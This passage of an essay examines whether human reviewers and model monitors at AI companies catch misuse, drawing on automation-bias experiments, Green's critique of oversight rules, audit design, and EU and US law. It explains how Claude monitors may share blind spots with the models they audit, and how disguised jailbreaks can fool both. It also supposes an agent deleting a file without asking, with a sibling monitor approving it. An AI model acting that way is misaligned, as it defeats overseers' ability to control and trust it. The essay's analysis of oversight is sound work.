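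When a high volume of flags leaves reviewers short of time, they rely on whichever answer is usually right, which can mean dismissing flags as well as agreeing with them. If nine in ten spam flags are correct, a hurried reviewer will approve bans too readily, which hurts innocent users. The same reviewer will get used to dismissing flags for a rare harm if eleven in twelve are wrong, and may dismiss the real one, which hurts the public. A company therefore can't fix both habits by telling its reviewers to be more skeptical of the machine.

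*Explainability and Hate Speech*, a 2024 study of professional moderators on a social platform, found that structured explanations accompanying a flag made them faster. It also found that when the explanations were generic, 80 percent of the moderators looked at them only when in doubt and another 12 percent ignored them, so these moderators were selective about using what the machine gave them. But a detailed explanation saves time partly by directing the moderator's attention, and a usage summary does the same.

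OpenAI and Anthropic don't appear to have published experiments on whether such a summary changes their reviewers' verdicts, so the evidence has to come from other professions.

### Experiments on automation bias

Automation bias, or relying too much on a machine, produces two kinds of error. A reviewer may ban an innocent user because a model recommended it, or may ignore a dangerous one because the model didn't flag them. Psychologists first studied the problem in aviation. In a 1999 experiment by Skitka and colleagues, students on a simulated flight task followed automated advice that their instruments contradicted, and missed events that the automated aid had not flagged.

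Some of the largest effects come from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of research on AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms, each with a suggested rating that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which built up trust, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct, but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the share fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent.

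The researchers made up the AI product and had it give wrong suggestions far more often than a hospital would tolerate. Reviewers at an AI company face even more errors when they judge flags for rare harms, and they may have learned to distrust those flags. The experiment is closer to the review of usage summaries. Anthropic's staff judged 96 percent of the underlying interaction summaries accurate enough, and a long run of good summaries could build the same trust as the ten correct suggestions.

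Training doesn't reliably stop people from relying on faulty AI advice. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases after a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate AI output critically. All of them could consult advice from ChatGPT, but for half of them the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three of the cases. That half scored 73.3 percent for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9 percent for the group with unaltered advice.

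This trial probably overstates how far the physicians deferred to the machine. The comparison group received good advice, which may have raised its scores and accounted for part of the gap. Physicians who ignored the bad advice but made their own mistakes would also have lowered their group's score. A third group with no advice would have separated these effects.

#### Citations that seem to support a wrong answer

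A newer experiment avoids that difficulty, and its design resembles Anthropic's usage summaries, which cite example interactions. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered questions about skin disease. Each physician first answered alone, then saw a language model's answer with its cited sources, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer.

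The model's advice helped on the whole, raising the physicians' accuracy from 70.8 to 82.6 percent. They corrected 110 wrong answers and abandoned 23 right ones. A company that stopped showing its reviewers model advice to prevent automation bias might therefore make more errors.

When the model was wrong and the physician had initially been right, physicians kept their own answer in 23 of 25 cases (92 percent) if they thought none of the citations supported the model's answer, but in only 8 of 23 (35 percent) if they thought at least one did. A difference this large is hard to explain by chance, even with such small groups. But Chanda and colleagues did not randomly assign which cases had citations that seemed supportive, so the physicians may have been less sure of themselves in the cases where a citation convinced them.

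This makes citations a weaker safeguard in account reviews than they seem. A reviewer who opens five cited interactions and finds that they fit the summary may become more confident in a summary that is wrong about the other 395. The physicians also had more protection than a reviewer who starts with the summary, because they had committed to an answer before they saw the model's.

#### Harsh errors and unfair advice

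The direction of a mistake can also affect whether people correct it less when they think a machine made it. *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes* (Dolan, 2026) describes an experiment by Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos with more than 1,300 Greek teachers. Each teacher graded student work that came with a wrong score of five out of ten, supposedly from either an AI system or a colleague. When the work deserved an eight, the teachers' final grades were 22 percent further from the correct grade if they thought the score came from AI rather than a colleague. When the work deserved a two, the supposed source made no significant difference.

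The teachers had rated AI as less fair and less competent than a colleague, but this distrust did not make them more careful. If account reviewers behave the same way, they will be slowest to correct the AI when it has flagged an innocent user. Reviewing accounts is quite different from grading homework, though, and reviewers who know that a mistake will close someone's account may take more care.

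People also don't reliably notice when a system is biased. The EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) summarizes a study in which human-resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring and lending decisions with AI recommendations. They followed a discriminatory system about as often as one designed to be fair. The participants saw individual cases, and discrimination shows up mainly across many cases. Reviewers who examine one flag at a time would have the same difficulty noticing that a classifier flags speakers of one language too often.

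#### Evidence in the other direction

Some experts rely on AI too little. Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, found that radiologists gave AI predictions less weight than they deserved, and that the predictions did not improve their performance on average. Information about the patient's circumstances did, which is a reason to show account reviewers the surrounding conversation, as OpenAI says it does, instead of only a score.

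The radiologists also treated their own information and the AI's prediction as independent, though both partly reflected the same evidence. An account reviewer can easily make the same mistake by counting a summary and the interactions it cites as separate evidence, even though the same model wrote the summary and chose the interactions.

Another trial, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for signs that doctors had copied a chatbot's assessments into their own notes. It found no systematic difference in diagnosis, tests or treatment between the notes of doctors who had received the chatbot's report and those of doctors who had not. A strength of the trial is that it studied real clinical work, but the result would be the same whether the doctors had weighed the report carefully or barely read it.

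Together, the experiments make it likely that a model's advice will mislead some reviewers, but they give no usable estimate of how many. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the outcome. Companies control the last two, so a company that measured the bias could reduce it.

Chanda and colleagues measured how often people adopt the machine's answer when they are wrong and it is right, and how often they keep their own when they are right and it is wrong. Both rates were about 64 percent in their study. These are better measures than the share of flags that reviewers uphold, because reviewers who agree with the model 95 percent of the time may have an excellent model or may not be reading the cases. An AI company could calculate the same two rates by giving its reviewers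 prepared cases, some with deliberately wrong summaries, and recording their judgment before and after they read the summary.

### Ben Green's criticism of human-oversight rules

Legislators often rely on human reviewers without asking for any such measurement. *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 laws, proposals and guidance documents on public-sector algorithms. Some restrict decisions based "solely" on automation, while others require that officials keep their discretion or that oversight be "meaningful".

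Green argues that the restriction on "solely" automated decisions is the easiest to evade, because any token human involvement satisfies the wording. For example, an employee could satisfy it by approving a list of 10,000 bans with one click. Giving people discretion to overrule an algorithm isn't much better, because they are bad at judging when to do so. Police in London thought that a facial-recognition system's matches were correct three times as often as they were. American judges frequently overruled risk scores, but usually to keep more people in jail, and they were often harsher toward Black defendants than toward white defendants with the same score.

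None of the policies defined "meaningful" oversight. They usually called for reviewers to understand the algorithm, but Green cites studies in which explanations made people trust wrong recommendations more. Under some guidance, a decision counts as automated if the reviewer almost never disagrees with the algorithm's recommendation. Green argues that frequent disagreement doesn't improve decisions if people disagree in the wrong cases.

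His second objection is that requiring a human reviewer makes a faulty system look safe enough to use, and when it fails, the blame falls on a low-ranking employee instead of the managers who chose it. The Tumbler Ridge lawsuits have so far named OpenAI and its chief executive instead, but that is because employees reportedly wanted to do more than their leaders allowed. If a hurried contractor had dismissed the flag, the company could have called it one person's mistake.

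Green's evidence only partly applies here. Much of it concerns predictions, such as whether a defendant will commit another crime, which nobody can check when making the decision. A reviewer can check whether a user asked for help with a phishing email by reading the conversation. Human review should therefore work better for bans based on what a user wrote than for referrals to the police, which depend on what a user may do. Even for predictions the evidence is mixed, since Green also cites a study in which child-welfare staff caught many of an algorithm's errors.

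He also defines human oversight narrowly, as a person's judgment when an algorithm produces a particular result, which corresponds to examining flags and deciding sanctions. The definition excludes setting rules and auditing results, which resemble the "institutional oversight" he recommends instead. Under his proposal, an agency would have to justify an algorithm in writing, with evidence that the planned human review works, and could use the algorithm only after public review and approval.

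Staff at AI companies write policies, test classifiers and sometimes publish the results. But Anthropic's harm tiers and OpenAI's criteria for calling the police take effect without approval from any outside body, and neither company has published evidence that its reviewers correct the models' mistakes. Some of these rules should not go through full public approval, because attackers would read them too, but a regulator could examine them in confidence. Publishing evidence about the reviewers would help attackers very little.

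### Models that check models of the same make

An audit may add little if the auditor shares the monitor's weaknesses. Anthropic monitors conversations with Claude using classifiers that are themselves Claude models. When the company used Clio to look for the classifiers' mistakes, it treated another Claude model's ratings as the correct answers. Sumers and colleagues wrote in 2025 that they were working on automated ways to measure the quality of their summaries, which would bring a model into the only step where staff had compared summaries with the originals.

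A shared blind spot can make a monitor look better than it is. Take 1,000 harmful conversations, of which the monitor flags 800. A related model then audits all of them. It recognizes 95 percent of the 800, but only 40 percent of the 200 that the monitor missed, because the same disguises fool both models. The audit finds 760 + 80 = 840 harmful conversations, and the company estimates the monitor's recall as

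760 ÷ 840 ≈ 90 percent,

when it is really 80 percent. Now let an unrelated auditor recognize 75 percent of each group. It finds 600 + 150 = 750, and the estimate is 600 ÷ 750 = 80 percent, which is correct. The unrelated auditor missed more of the harm and still gave the better estimate, because its mistakes had nothing to do with the monitor's.

Anthropic hasn't published how often its monitors and the models they watch fail on the same conversations, so it is unclear how far Claude models share blind spots. There are reasons to think the overlap is incomplete. A jailbreak is designed to get a model to answer, while the monitor has different instructions and only has to recognize the attempt. A monitor that also reads the answer may find it openly harmful even if the request was well disguised. The overlap is more worrying when the agent itself misbehaves, because a model that treats deleting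 a file without asking as acceptable may also approve the deletion when it monitors another copy.

#### Random audits

People can read a random sample without any model choosing it. *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?* (2026) applies this method to Bluesky, a social network that already uses both software and human moderators. Two people labeled each post by hand, and a third settled disagreements. They judged that 83.7 percent of the posts Bluesky had moderated were unsafe, so its moderators were mostly right when they acted. But 2.7 percent of randomly chosen posts were also unsafe, or 27,000 per million.

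AI developers could also have people review a sample of their own traffic, though this would reduce the privacy of the users in the sample. Sampling would work for spam or sexual content, but companies depend on AI models to find the rarest harms because only models can read all the traffic.

#### Different models

A developer could have another company's model do some of the auditing. Sending customers' conversations to a competitor would be hard to justify, but the developer could run a downloadable model on its own machines. That model may be weaker, but this matters less for auditing than for monitoring, as the example with the 75 percent auditor shows.

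The models' mistakes would not be fully independent, because most language models learn from much of the same text. They may all fail on a request in a language with little written material online. A probe adds variety of a different kind, which is why combining one with a classifier worked well in Anthropic's tests.

#### Outside tips and reviewers

Tips from outsiders don't depend on the company's models. Anthropic learned from such tips about two of the nine influence operations in its September report, and about the contractors who misused an API key. But a tip only helps if somebody acts on it, and OpenAI answered just one of the twenty reports that CCDH sent through OpenAI's European form. Outsiders also notice only misuse that leaves traces in public, so they would miss a person who is quietly learning to make a poison.

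External reviewers could look for what tips can't reveal, if the company let them. So far, the company usually chooses the reviewers and decides how much they may see. The outside groups that studied Claude's users in 2026 worked from descriptions that Anthropic's staff had read and sometimes edited. This was a sensible way to protect users, but the researchers could not check whether the descriptions were accurate. An auditor with confidential access to a random sample of flags, bans and unflagged conversations could fill in most of the unknown cells in the table above. A company has little reason to invite such an auditor unless a law requires it or its competitors do the same.

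### What the law requires after release

European law has begun to require outside audits for part of one product, ChatGPT. On August 31, 2026, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a "very large online search engine" under the Digital Services Act, according to Law Society of Ireland's *ChatGPT faces extra obligations under DSA* (2026). OpenAI must now assess and reduce the service's systemic risks and undergo a yearly independent audit. Slaughter and May's *ChatGPT, Reddit and Roblox join the DSA big leagues* (2026) gives January 2027 as the deadline for complying.

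KPMG, an accounting firm, compared the audit reports on services already under these rules and found that auditors in the latest round gave the most negative opinions on content moderation duties, especially the duty to handle complaints properly. That duty applies to online platforms but not to search engines, so an audit of ChatGPT as a search engine may never examine how OpenAI handles complaints from people whose accounts it has closed.

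Article 14 of the EU AI Act covers human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that screen job applicants or assess borrowers, and names automation bias as something overseers must stay aware of. A developer's own misuse monitor isn't on the high-risk list. Article 55, which is more relevant to Anthropic and OpenAI, requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to keep assessing and reducing systemic risks and to report serious incidents to the authorities without undue delay.

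Both companies have also signed the code of practice that accompanies these duties. It commits them to monitor their models after release and to give independent evaluators access to the models for that purpose. The evaluators can test how a model behaves, but this access doesn't entitle them to read customers' conversations or check how staff handled a flag.

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to follow what they publish. They must report a critical safety incident to the state within 15 days, or alert an authority within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025 and taking effect in January 2027, allows 72 hours for reporting.

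These laws deal with disasters. California defines a catastrophic risk as one that could, in a single incident, kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over a billion dollars of damage, and it counts only certain routes to that harm, such as expert help with a biological weapon. The attack in Tumbler Ridge would not qualify. The California law also protects employees responsible for safety who report a catastrophic danger to the authorities, but it does not protect an employee who thinks their superiors are wrong not to call the police about one violent user. Neither the AI Act nor the two state laws set a minimum for how many flags a person must examine, or require a developer to test whether its reviewers notice when the model is wrong.
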